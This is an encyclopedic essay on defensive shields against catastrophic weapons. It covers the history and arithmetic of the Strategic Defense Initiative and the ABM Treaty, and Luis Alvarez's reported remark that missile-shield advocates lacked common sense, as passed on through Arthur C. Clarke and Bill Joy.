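# Defensive shields against catastrophic technologies, and Luis Alvarez's criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative

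## What a defensive shield is, and what the Strategic Defense Initiative set out to build

In debates about catastrophic technologies, a shield is a system that stops or weakens a weapon, organism or machine after someone has launched or released it. Examples include an interceptor rocket that destroys a nuclear warhead in flight and a filter that keeps an engineered virus out of a building. The best-known attempt to build a shield is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American missile defence research programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Critics nicknamed it "Star Wars". The physicist Luis Alvarez reportedly thought its advocates were very bright but lacked common sense, and the computer scientist Bill Joy later cited that remark in criticising proposed shields against other technologies.

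Governments have other ways of dealing with such dangers. They can try to prevent the weapon from existing, by treaty, by policing materials or by declining to do the research. They can deter its use by threatening a punishment worse than any gain. They can also prepare to recover, with hospitals, food stocks and spare equipment. A shield acts after prevention and deterrence have failed but before the damage is complete. It can overlap with recovery, since a drug that patients take after infection but before they fall ill could count as either.

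A shield is attractive largely because it does not rely on the attacker's good sense. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, states that with a nearly perfect missile defence, American survival "would no longer depend on the rationality of Soviet decisions", only on the Soviet Union's inability to do mortal damage. Unlike a threat of retaliation, a shield can also stop a missile launched by accident.

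### Area defence, point defence and leakage

Area defence protects a whole country or population, while point defence protects a few hardened targets, such as the underground concrete silos that house a country's own long-range missiles. The two differ in how much leakage is acceptable. Leakage is the share of an attack that gets past the defence.

If a shield lets through 5 per cent of an attack of 1,000 warheads, fifty reach their targets. Fifty warheads aimed at a force of 1,000 missile silos would destroy at most fifty of them and leave the owner with nearly the whole force, but fifty aimed at cities would cause an unprecedented disaster. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of the main US association of physicists, estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles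 to rubble. A defender with too few interceptors for every silo can also concentrate them on some silos to make sure those survive and give up the rest, which no government could decently do with its cities.

Between no defence and a perfect one there are many grades, and the Office of Technology Assessment sorted them by what would survive a Soviet attack:

- At the lowest grade a useful fraction of American silos would survive, while cities would have little or no protection.
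- The next grade could save most silos or a large part of the urban population, but not both.
- A stronger defence could save most silos whatever the Soviet Union did, though many cities would still be lost if it aimed everything at them.
- At the highest grade, Soviet planners could not be confident of destroying any city at all. Even then a few weapons might get through.

A defender who cannot build one barrier with low leakage can build several in a row. If the layers fail independently of one another, their leakages multiply, so that for three layers

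total leakage = L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Three layers that each let a fifth of the attack through would together let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of it, or eight warheads in 1,000. Supporters of SDI relied on this reasoning. *Strategic Defense*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that no single layer needs to be perfect, because each layer leaves fewer targets for the next. An attacker would also have to find a different way around each layer, and these methods might conflict. The arithmetic holds only if the layers fail independently. Layers that share satellites or computers can all fail from one cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

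### The phases of a missile's flight

Designers usually assign the layers to different phases of the missile's flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres and takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. Its engines burn only at the beginning. The warhead then coasts under gravity, and "ballistic" refers to this unpowered arc.

The boost phase, when the missile's engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust plume is bright and easy to track, and the missile is still in one piece. An interceptor that hits early enough stops the missile from releasing any warheads or decoys. Physics Today's *Boost phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles* gives this as a main attraction of the approach. The American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft must typically start within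 about 500 kilometres of the point of interception, fly at five kilometres a second or more, and take off less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Because these conditions were hard to meet against launch sites deep inside a country as large as the Soviet Union, designers turned to weapons in orbit, or to beams that travel at or near the speed of light.

The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops, and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The missile may release several warheads, each on course for a different target, together with decoys. (Specialists in the 1980s often counted this release as a separate "post-boost" phase of a few minutes.) The defender has the most time in this phase, but warheads are also hardest to identify. Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so flimsy decoys, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation all keep pace with the real warheads.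 Radars and infrared sensors can detect these objects but cannot easily distinguish the warheads among them. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can also blind the sensors, and a successful interception may set one off.

The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and lasts about a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the explosion. Interceptors must therefore be close to what they protect, and one battery can cover at most a city or a military base. *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*, in Science News, describes terminal defence as a useful back-up for sensitive sites but impractical for a large country. A plan to protect all of the United States must intercept most of the warheads earlier.

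### Mutual assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were nearing the point where each could destroy the other's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Neither government could gain by striking first, because the other would retaliate with its surviving weapons. The arrangement works only while both populations stay exposed, so many strategists came to regard area defence as a threat.

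They worried that a defence would lead to an arms race and that it might tempt its owner to strike first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary until 1968, thought it virtually certain that Soviet leaders would respond to an American defence by building up their missile force. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles that survived a first strike by its owner. President Richard Nixon acknowledged this concern in March 1969, when he gave up a plan for interceptors near large cities and chose to defend missile silos instead. He explained that even the heaviest defence of the cities could not prevent a catastrophic number of deaths in an all-out attack, and that it might look like "the prelude to an offensive strategy threatening the Soviet deterrent".

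Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its first article banned any defence of the national territory, but the treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptors. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national system. These limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to reach the other. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site.

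Another article, which mattered more for what came later, banned both parties from developing, testing or deploying defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Laboratory research remained legal. Either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the United States left in 2002.

The Soviet Union kept its one system around Moscow. The United States put its system, Safeguard, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect missile silos. Safeguard had two layers, with thirty long-range Spartan missiles to intercept incoming warheads above the atmosphere and seventy short-range Sprints to intercept any that got through. Both types carried nuclear warheads. The first missiles went on ready status in April 1975. Lang (2017), an Army historian writing in *SMDC History*, dates full operation to 28 September,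 while the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) dates it to 1 October.

According to Lang, the House Appropriations Committee recommended closing the site on the day it became fully operational. The mission ended on 10 February 1976. Safeguard had met its specifications, but a hundred interceptors could stop at most a hundred warheads, and the government judged that this benefit was too small to justify the cost. The Army removed the missiles and kept one of the two big radars for early warning.

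### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993

Reagan disliked mutual assured destruction, which he compared to a suicide pact. On 23 March 1983 he gave a televised speech on defence. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) counts 80 per cent of the speech's 4,500 words as an argument for rearming against the Soviet Union. The passage on missile defence, Reagan's *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), came at the end. Reagan granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but asked whether it would not be better "to save lives than to avenge them". He called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

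Reagan proposed no particular weapon or design. He warned that the work would probably take decades and promised to respect the ABM Treaty. He also conceded the strategists' point that defences paired with offensive forces could look aggressive to other countries.

Many listeners took this as a promise of a complete shield over the American population, but in 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the official programme did not appear to aim at protecting the population against a determined Soviet effort to get through. Officials said research would first look for defences that cost less than the weapons needed to penetrate them. In the early or mid-1990s the government would decide whether to develop them for deployment around the end of the century. The two superpowers would then negotiate, adding defences while they cut their missiles, until neither could destroy the other.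 This final stage relied on disarmament as well as interception, and it also needed separate defences against bombers and cruise missiles, which SDI did not cover.

The Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization in 1984 under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, a former head of the Space Shuttle programme. The administration planned to spend about $33 billion on research in the first six years.

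Most of the early effort went into beam weapons for the boost phase, including lasers in orbit, ground-based lasers with relay mirrors in space, particle beams, and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. No official design for a whole system yet existed, so the Office of Technology Assessment sketched one to show the scale of the job. The sketch begins with ground-based rockets for the terminal phase, then adds longer-range rockets that can reach warheads above the atmosphere. It next adds interceptors in orbit and satellites that use laser light to tell warheads from decoys, and then ground-based lasers and mirrors for the boost phase. Computers would have to track thousands or possibly hundreds of thousands of objects at once, assign a weapon to each real target, and detect which shots had missed.

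In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society that included some of the laser's inventors published a review of the beam weapons. Every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. The panel thought it would take another decade of research to tell whether such weapons were possible.

Abrahamson had already changed course. From late 1986 his office promoted a system of rockets called Phase I. Large satellites, or "garages", would each carry small interceptors to fire at rising missiles, and ground-based interceptors would target the warheads that got through. A year earlier, Abrahamson had told a senator that he would not recommend deploying a very similar scheme. Critics pointed out that a single anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and all its interceptors. Cost estimates rose from $40 billion to $100 billion by April 1988.

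In 1987 Lowell Wood and Edward Teller, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed solving this problem by getting rid of the garages. In their scheme, Brilliant Pebbles, each interceptor would orbit alone, with its own sensors and computer, and would destroy a missile by colliding with it. An enemy would have to destroy the pebbles one at a time. The scheme needed many interceptors, because a satellite in low orbit spends only a few minutes over any one country. Keeping 700 above the Soviet Union would take about 7,000 in orbit, according to an early calculation. The office adopted the design as its baseline in 1990. Teller had put the cost at about $10 billion, but by 1990 the estimate was $55 billion for 4,600 interceptors.

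By then the Soviet bloc was breaking up, and a massed attack came to seem less likely than a small one, an accidental launch, or a shorter-range missile fired by another state. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush approved a reduced plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, which aimed to stop up to 200 missiles instead of thousands. It kept Brilliant Pebbles and added mobile ground-based interceptors, at a projected cost of $41 billion over a decade.

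Brilliant Pebbles lost its budget fights in Congress and was cancelled in 1993. That year the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and shifted its focus to ground-based interceptors and defence against shorter-range missiles. The Center for History and New Media at George Mason University puts spending on SDI at more than $60 billion by the end of the century, with no working system produced. That total covers years well after 1993, so it must include some of the successor organization's work. The idea of a layered national shield has since returned in the Golden Dome programme, which the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* calls the boldest venture in missile defence since SDI.

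## What Luis Alvarez said about missile defence, and how the remark was passed on

Luis Alvarez (1911–1988) was an American experimental physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1968. His reputation as a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative is based on one remark, which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published nearly ten years after Alvarez died. According to Clarke, Alvarez once told him that the advocates of a national missile shield were "very bright guys with no common sense", but Clarke did not report any argument for this view.

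### From Alvarez to Clarke to Joy

Alvarez and Clarke met in England in 1943. Alvarez had come to test Ground-Controlled Approach, a radar system that let controllers on the ground talk a pilot down to the runway in darkness or fog. Clarke was a young Royal Air Force officer who later took over the equipment. They stayed friends, so Clarke was well placed to hear Alvarez's private opinions. In *The risk of raining stones*, a 1997 book review in Times Higher Education, Clarke recalled that he had dedicated his novel *Glide Path* to Alvarez and modelled its main character on him. He also quoted from the last letter Alvarez sent him.

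Clarke published the remark in "Presidents, Experts, and Asteroids", an essay in *Science* on 5 June 1998. The passage does not say when Alvarez made it. If he was talking about SDI, he must have made it between March 1983, when Reagan announced the programme, and September 1988, when Alvarez died. Clarke therefore published it at least nine years after hearing it, when Alvarez could no longer correct the wording.

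In the sentence before the remark, Clarke allowed that local defences might be possible "at vast expense", but dismissed "the much touted idea of a national umbrella" as nonsense. He then presented Alvarez's words as a comment on the advocates of "such schemes". The remark therefore seems to concern a shield over the whole country, and it leaves open what Alvarez thought about defending missile silos.

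Clarke reprinted the essay in a 1999 collection under the title "Science and Society". The following spring Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Before recommending that people give up the most dangerous research, he considered shields and rejected them. His evidence from missile defence was Clarke's passage, which included Alvarez's remark. Joy also rejected a proposed shield against self-copying nanomachines, and wrote that similar difficulties would affect shields against robotics and genetic engineering. The extension to these technologies was Joy's own, since Alvarez's comment was about missile defence.

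The remark also supported the essay's theme of common sense, since a Nobel laureate had found that quality lacking in the promoters of missile shields. A few pages earlier, Joy had praised the astronomer Carl Sagan's "simple common sense", which he thought many leading advocates of the new technologies lacked. He had also written about his grandmother, a nurse whose common sense made her wary of antibiotics.

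Other accounts of Alvarez's life do little to confirm the remark. The physicist Richard Garwin would have had good reason to repeat it, because he was a friend of Alvarez and a prominent opponent of SDI. In May 1985 he and Henry Kendall, chairman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, presented an appeal against space-based defences from more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates. They called the programme "naive and militarily foolhardy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). Yet Garwin did not mention SDI in *Alvarez on Alvarez*, his 1987 review of Alvarez's autobiography, or in his memorial tribute, *Luis W. Alvarez*. *Book spotlight* (2025), an American Institute of Physics article on Alec Nevala-Lee's biography *Collisions*, does not mention it either. These omissions prove little, since reviews and obituaries seldom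 record private conversation, but the evidence for the remark still depends on Clarke's account.

### Clarke's own views on missile defence

By February 1985 Clarke had called plans for a shield in space "technological obscenities" and urged the American government to fly joint missions with the Soviet Union instead. He admitted that this would be excruciatingly difficult and would require a different political climate. In the Toronto Star piece *Isaac Asimov*, Asimov named Clarke and himself as science fiction writers who opposed Star Wars.

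Clarke also used one of his own stories to criticise the programme. The blog Shoto Press quotes a lecture he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) during the SDI years, in which he referred the audience to his 1951 short story "Superiority". In it, a space fleet with better science loses a war to a less advanced enemy because its leaders keep replacing reliable weapons with more ambitious ones that arrive late or fail in battle.

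In his 1998 essay, Clarke made two claims about missile defence. The first was that local systems might let through "only" a few per cent of attacking missiles. He put "only" in quotation marks, presumably because even that much leakage would be disastrous for cities. He gave no calculation to support the figure.

Clarke also suspected that a total defence might be possible "in a century or so", but thought that the same technology would produce weapons so much worse than ballistic missiles that nobody would bother with anything so primitive. He did not explain how. One plausible explanation is that a beam able to destroy hundreds of rising missiles within minutes, from thousands of kilometres away, could destroy satellites or aircraft just as quickly. Clarke called his crystal ball "often cloudy", and Joy relied on the forecast more heavily than that caveat justifies.

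Clarke supported defence against asteroids. His 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama* introduced Spaceguard, a network of radars and telescopes that would look for asteroids heading for Earth. In his Times Higher Education review he recommended meeting such an asteroid in space and nudging it aside with a modest rocket, which could work if astronomers gave enough warning. The same review poked fun at "under-employed star warriors looking for new targets" and at Edward Teller's proposal to keep hydrogen bombs in orbit for use against asteroids. An asteroid follows a predictable path and releases no decoys. Clarke never compared asteroids with missiles in those terms, but the difference would explain why he supported asteroid defence and ridiculed missile defence.

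### Alvarez's record on weapons

Many scientists opposed SDI in the 1980s, and some of them disliked nuclear weapons in general. Alvarez had spent years building weapons and advising the government on them, so his criticism was harder to dismiss as pacifism.

In 1944 Alvarez joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. In the plutonium bomb, explosive charges around a ball of plutonium had to go off together to squeeze it evenly. As Garwin explains, a timing error of ten nanoseconds would distort the shock wave by about a tenth of a millimetre, and ordinary blasting caps had errors 10,000 times as large. Alvarez proposed firing a wire in each charge with a high-voltage capacitor. For the first trial he connected an ordinary detonator wire, made for a six-volt battery, to a capacitor charged to 15,000 volts. The method worked, and it was also safer because it didn't need the sensitive primer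 explosive. Alvarez later watched the first nuclear test and the bombing of Hiroshima from aircraft.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence, the head of his laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. This set them against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. Alvarez testified against Oppenheimer at Oppenheimer's 1954 security clearance hearing, which outraged many physicists, according to AIP. Teller, then an ally of Alvarez, also testified against Oppenheimer, and thirty years later became one of the chief promoters of SDI. Alvarez named nobody in the criticism of SDI that Clarke reported, so we can only guess whether he had Teller in mind.

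Alvarez also consulted for the US Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. He belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, and to the President's Science Advisory Committee. In 1957 he served on a panel that he described as the first group of outsiders to see the secrets of the National Security Agency.

Despite this experience, Alvarez could still misjudge a project. Lawrence wanted to produce plutonium for weapons with an enormous particle accelerator. It would fire deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at a target to release neutrons, which would turn uranium into plutonium. Reactors could already do this, so the expense made sense only if the uranium to run them was scarce. Alvarez took charge of building the machine, called the Materials Testing Accelerator, at a new site in Livermore, California. The AIP article calls the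 project a boondoggle. Garwin admired Alvarez's habit of looking for evidence against his own ideas, but wrote that "for once" he had not looked at the data himself. If he had, he would have found that there was plenty of uranium for the reactors, which were also much cheaper.

Livermore later became the site of the weapons laboratory where Teller and Lowell Wood proposed Brilliant Pebbles. A sceptic could cite the accelerator as proof that Alvarez misjudged large military projects. He may also have learned from it how easily able physicists commit to a huge machine before checking whether anyone needs it.

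### The Vixen radar

Alvarez also had first-hand experience of defeating a defence. Early in the Second World War, Allied aircraft used radar to find German submarines on the surface. The submarines then began to carry receivers that detected the radar. A steadily strengthening signal meant that an aircraft was closing in, and the crew could dive before it arrived. Alvarez, then working at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, found a way to make this warning misleading.

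His method uses the fact that the two sides receive different signals. The radar's pulse travels one way to the submarine, and its strength there falls with the square of the range, R. The echo has to travel back as well, and spreads out again on the return trip, so its strength at the aircraft falls with the fourth power of the range. If the radar transmits with power P, then

signal at the submarine ∝ P / R²

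echo at the aircraft ∝ P / R⁴

At constant power, halving the range makes the submarine's signal four times stronger and the aircraft's echo sixteen times stronger. Alvarez's system, Vixen, reduced the power during the approach in proportion to the cube of the range. With P ∝ R³, the two relations become

signal at the submarine ∝ R

echo at the aircraft ∝ 1 / R

Halving the range now halves the signal at the submarine and doubles the echo. If an aircraft approaches from 16 kilometres to 2 kilometres, its radar cuts the transmitted power by a factor of 512. The submarine's signal drops to an eighth, as if the aircraft were flying away, while the echo becomes eight times stronger. Any exponent of the range between two and four would produce both effects, and the cube is halfway between them.

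The warning receiver still measured the signal correctly, since Vixen did not jam or damage it. The crew wrongly assumed that the radar's power stayed constant. Garwin credits the system with allowing aircraft to destroy surfaced submarines again. But it depended on secrecy. A captain who knew about it could have dived at the first faint signal, though he would then have spent more time underwater, where submarines of that period were slow.

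### What "no common sense" could mean

Taken literally, the remark is about people, and there were reasons why SDI might attract very bright ones. The Scientist's *So They Say* observed that the programme offered a brilliant scientist some of the hardest problems in physics and eased the conscience, because the weapons were defensive. Asimov put much of the support down to money. But some supporters had considered the drawbacks, including the novelist Robert Heinlein, who wrote in early 1985 that he backed Star Wars "despite its glaring faults" because he knew of nothing better (McCray 2013, *This is grim death*). Not every eminent physicist outside the programme joined the campaign against it. Robert Wilson signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' position paper, but Arno Penzias, who shared a Nobel Prize with him, refused. Physics Today reported that Penzias called the paper "more polemic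 than science".

Other critics published their reasoning, some of them in a technical critique of space-based defence for Scientific American. Any argument attributed to Alvarez has to be a reconstruction. The arguments that follow fit his experience and the debate of the time, but nobody has shown that he held them.

He may have meant that a system can fail even when each of its parts works. The column Science Musings (1986) pointed out that SDI needed breakthroughs in materials, lasers, electronics, power plants and software. Even with all of them, the combined system could fail. If an interception takes ten steps, from detecting the launch to hitting the missile, and each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will work only about 60 per cent of the time. Engineers usually find the weak points by testing the whole machine, as the Los Alamos team did with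 the plutonium bomb in July 1945, but nobody could stage a full Soviet attack to test a missile shield.

Particle accelerators worked well in the laboratory, but earlier attempts to turn them into weapons had failed. Alvarez had designed the first proton linear accelerator, and his close colleague Wolfgang Panofsky studied proton beams as weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s. In *Footnotes on particle-beam weapon history*, Panofsky (2007) recalled calculating that the air would scatter such a beam too much unless the protons had energies of many billions of electronvolts. The beams also had serious stability problems. The Pentagon took up the idea again in 1958 and abandoned it after a decade of heavy spending. SDI's designers hoped to avoid the scattering by placing their particle beams in orbit, so the earlier failure did not prove that theirs would fail too.

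The American Physical Society's 1987 review found SDI's beam weapons far from ready, and The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* notes that the only technical challenge to the review came from two SDI scientists, one of them Wood. But Alvarez probably would not have seen missing technology alone as a sign of poor sense, because he had dealt with timing errors at Los Alamos that were 10,000 times too large.

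Vixen suggests a different argument, that an opponent adapts. The physical obstacles facing the physicists at Los Alamos did not change in response to their work. SDI's designers faced a government that would have years to study the shield and find a false assumption in it, as Alvarez had done with the submarines' receivers. Bright people who treated missile defence as a pure engineering problem would miss this. But Vixen supports the argument only in part, because it was itself a response to receivers that the Germans had introduced to counter airborne radar. Defenders can adapt too, and the result depends on how quickly and cheaply each side can respond to the other.

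Alvarez may also have had in mind how good a defence of cities must be. The British did not have to stop every German raid in 1940. If a defence shoots down a tenth of the bombers on each raid and the attacker cannot replace them, only about a third of the force is left after ten raids. With nuclear weapons, each bomber that got through on the first raid could destroy a city. According to a book from the National Academies, the US Air Force's scientific advisers faced this problem in 1949. Attrition had won the Battle of Britain, but a defence against atomic bombers had to be nearly perfect, and the United States then had no integrated air defence.

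Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, made a similar comparison in *Interview with Jack Ruina* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986). He said that nobody managed to shoot down Germany's V-2 rockets, but that this mattered little militarily because the rockets did not do much damage.

This last reconstruction fits Clarke's wording best, because Clarke had just separated local defences from a national umbrella. It also makes the remark narrower than Joy's use of it suggests. In a 1986 letter to Physics Today, a supporter of SDI argued that even the objections of Garwin and Nobel laureate Hans Bethe applied only to a defence good enough to effectively disarm the Soviet Union. If Alvarez meant the same, he could have called the national shield foolish and still approved of a system to protect missile silos.

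## The case for a missile shield, complete or partial

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) wanted two different kinds of shield, complete and partial. A complete shield would stop almost every missile, so the United States could give up the threat of retaliation. A partial shield would let many warheads through but protect enough American missiles to make retaliation more certain. Most arguments for SDI support only one of these shields. A person could consistently want one and reject the other, as Alvarez may have done.

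### The moral case for a complete shield

Under deterrence, the United States protected Americans by threatening to kill millions of Soviet civilians, who had little say in what their government did. Reagan thought people should find a better way to treat other countries than "threatening their existence". He was also negotiating for deep cuts in nuclear arms, but he pointed out that even successful cuts would leave both countries relying on mutual threats.

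Soviet leaders might also doubt that any president would carry out the threat. The United States had promised to defend its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, but keeping that promise would have invited a Soviet strike on American cities. A shield over the American population would make the promise easier to believe.

Reagan offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union to calm the fear that a shielded America might strike first. Yonas, in *Sword of Heat*, a memoir of his time as SDI's first chief scientist, calls this offer the most controversial part of the proposal. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov dismissed the whole plan as a plot to disarm his country. The historian Peter Westwick (2008), in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, believes that Reagan was sincere but adds that the Soviets did not believe him. They had some reason for doubt. Garwin (1986), in *Space Defense*,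 a speech in San Francisco, remarked that nobody in the administration except the president took the offer seriously. Handing over the designs would also have shown Soviet engineers where to look for weaknesses.

### New physics and the Fletcher study

The moral argument depends on an almost perfect shield, and Reagan's confidence that scientists could build one came partly from Edward Teller. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) traces Reagan's interest in missile defence to a visit to Teller's laboratory in 1967. In a reply to a letter from Hall in *The Whistle Blower*, the journalist Robert Scheer argued that Reagan's hope rested on the X-ray laser, which Teller had promoted to him in 1982. But according to Yonas, the White House Science Council had advised against using high-power lasers for missile defence in a study of its own.

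After the speech, James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led about fifty scientists and engineers in a study of whether the goal was feasible. The unclassified summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), lists what had changed since the 1960s. At that time, engineers had no reliable way to hit a missile in its boost phase, but lasers, particle beams and homing projectiles now offered several. They had also lacked a credible way to tell warheads from decoys. Fletcher's team expected new sensors to track each object from its release, and thought an attacker would find it very hard to fool several kinds of sensor at once.

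The team considered attacks of up to 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, or more. Since one missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, destroying it early could leave the later layers with a hundred fewer targets. The team also thought that three layers, each letting through 10 per cent of the warheads that reached it, would probably cost less than a single layer that let through 0.1 per cent. Even at that rate, thirty of 30,000 warheads would get through, enough to hit thirty cities.

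Fletcher's team called the technical challenges "great but not insurmountable". Yonas, who led the panel on beam weapons, quotes the team's conclusion that, on an optimistic view of the new technologies, engineers could eventually make a robust missile defence work. But the hardest problems, including keeping satellites working under attack and developing tools to write about ten million lines of battle software, would probably need ten to twenty years of research. Yonas concluded that success would also depend on whether the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles. The study therefore supports a research programme better than it supports Reagan's promise.

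The physicist Robert Jastrow, founder of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was more confident. In *The War Against "Star Wars"*, published in the magazine Commentary in December 1984, he attacked the arithmetic of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had calculated that a shield would need 2,400 laser satellites. Jastrow worked the problem out with a map, a sheet of celluloid and a pin through the North Pole, and got about 200. Computer studies at Livermore gave 90. The Union had also put the weight of an orbiting particle accelerator at 40,000 tons, when the right figure was about 25. All the errors made the shield look worse. Jastrow blamed unconscious bias, because theorists check a result less carefully when it agrees with what they expect.

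Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin, Carl Sagan and three colleagues replied to Jastrow in March 1985. They admitted both errors, which they had already corrected in public, but argued that the number of satellites depends on what the Soviet Union does. They took a Livermore estimate of 120 lasers to deal with 1,400 missiles, each exposed for 150 seconds. Suppose the Soviet Union added 3,000 missiles with faster-burning engines, which left the lasers only 40 seconds. The additional lasers needed would be

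120 × (3,000 / 1,400) × (150 / 40) ≈ 964.

At Jastrow's price of $1 billion per satellite, the United States would spend nearly $1 trillion to counter missiles costing about $50 billion. Jastrow had claimed that the number of satellites grows only with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require only twice as many satellites. Ashton Carter, who had written a paper on the subject for the Office of Technology Assessment, replied that this would hold only if the missiles were spread evenly over an enormous area. Jastrow had found real mistakes, but a correct count of the satellites needed against the existing Soviet force did not show that a shield could work against one redesigned to defeat it.

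Teller supported Jastrow in the same issue. He compared the critics to the physicists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb and, by his account, called it both infeasible and too terrible to build. The bomb worked, and the Soviet Union had already begun its own. The precedent shows that eminent physicists can misjudge what is feasible, although the hydrogen bomb, unlike a missile shield, did not have to overcome an opponent's countermeasures to work.

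Jastrow and Teller disagreed about which technology the shield should use. Jastrow relied on lasers and particle beams in orbit, but Teller had said that lasers in space would be terribly expensive and that an enemy could destroy them before attacking.

### Silo defence and the uncertainty argument

While Fletcher's team examined the technology, a second panel, under Fred Hoffman, considered the strategy. In *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, Hoffman (1983) warned that a nearly leakproof defence might take a very long time or prove unattainable. He recommended building "intermediate" systems along the way, because he thought they would be useful in themselves.

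One use of a shield was to protect missile silos. In *Is Strategic Defense Criticism Obsolete?* (1986), Robinson, a defence journalist turned contractor, estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy up to 90 per cent of America's Minuteman missiles by aiming two warheads at each silo, while an American attack would destroy only about 15 per cent of the Soviet force. If a defence saved enough silos, Soviet leaders would again have to expect retaliation from the surviving missiles. Even Bethe, Garwin and their colleagues conceded that silo defence made technical sense, although they did not think the United States needed it yet and thought space weapons were unsuited to it.

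Hoffman's broader claim was that even a leaky defence deters, because it makes an attacker unsure of success. The argument has four premises:

1. Soviet planners would start a nuclear attack only to achieve a definite military result, such as destroying nearly all the American silos.
2. They would want to be confident of that result before they began.
3. A defence stops some of the warheads, and the attacker cannot know in advance how many or which ones.
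4. The attacker can regain confidence only by aiming many more warheads at each target, and may not have enough of them.

If all four hold, the planners decide not to attack.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker must destroy at least nine out of ten silos, and that every warhead that arrives destroys its silo. Without a defence, ten warheads are enough. Now suppose the defence stops each warhead with a probability of one half, independently of the others. With n warheads aimed at each silo, the chance of destroying a given silo is p = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance of destroying at least nine is p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p).

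| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying a given silo | Chance of destroying at least nine of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 24% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 87% |
| 5 | 97% | 96% |

A defence that misses half the warheads has forced the attacker to send fifty instead of ten.

The same defence looks weaker when it protects 1,000 silos. Chance averages out over so many targets, so an attacker who sent four warheads at each silo could be almost certain of destroying 900. That would take 4,000 warheads, and Robinson put the Soviet ICBM force at 6,000. The attacker should worry more about not knowing how good the defence is. If it stops nine warheads in ten instead of one in two, the attacker needs 27 warheads per silo for the same result, and no test short of war would show which figure was right.

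Hoffman's own example had four layers, each stopping half of the warheads that reached it, so about 6 per cent would get through. If 5,000 warheads were aimed at cities, some 300 would arrive, which he acknowledged would be catastrophic. But an attacker would need at least thirty warheads to hit one chosen target, and two or three times as many for high confidence. At sixty per target, 5,000 warheads would cover only 83 targets. Robinson went much further and wrote that even a single layer would make the attacker use 100 warheads for an even chance of destroying one target. He presented this as the effect of a limited defence, but if the interceptions are independent, his figure implies that fewer than one warhead in a hundred gets through.

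The case for a partial shield is strongest when the attack is small. In a European war, Soviet commanders might have fired a few nuclear warheads at the ports and airfields that received American reinforcements, hoping that fear of escalation would prevent a full reply. A modest defence would have forced them to fire far more, and Hoffman thought they could not count on the war staying limited after an attack that large.

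Garwin rejected the first premise. He found it hard to name any nuclear attack that would give the Soviet Union a military gain without SDI and that a modest defence would prevent. A defence could stop Soviet planners from destroying the 500 odd-numbered Minuteman silos, he observed, but they had no reason to want to destroy them. The certainty of retaliation deterred them, and the United States could retaliate with missiles on submarines as well as those in silos.

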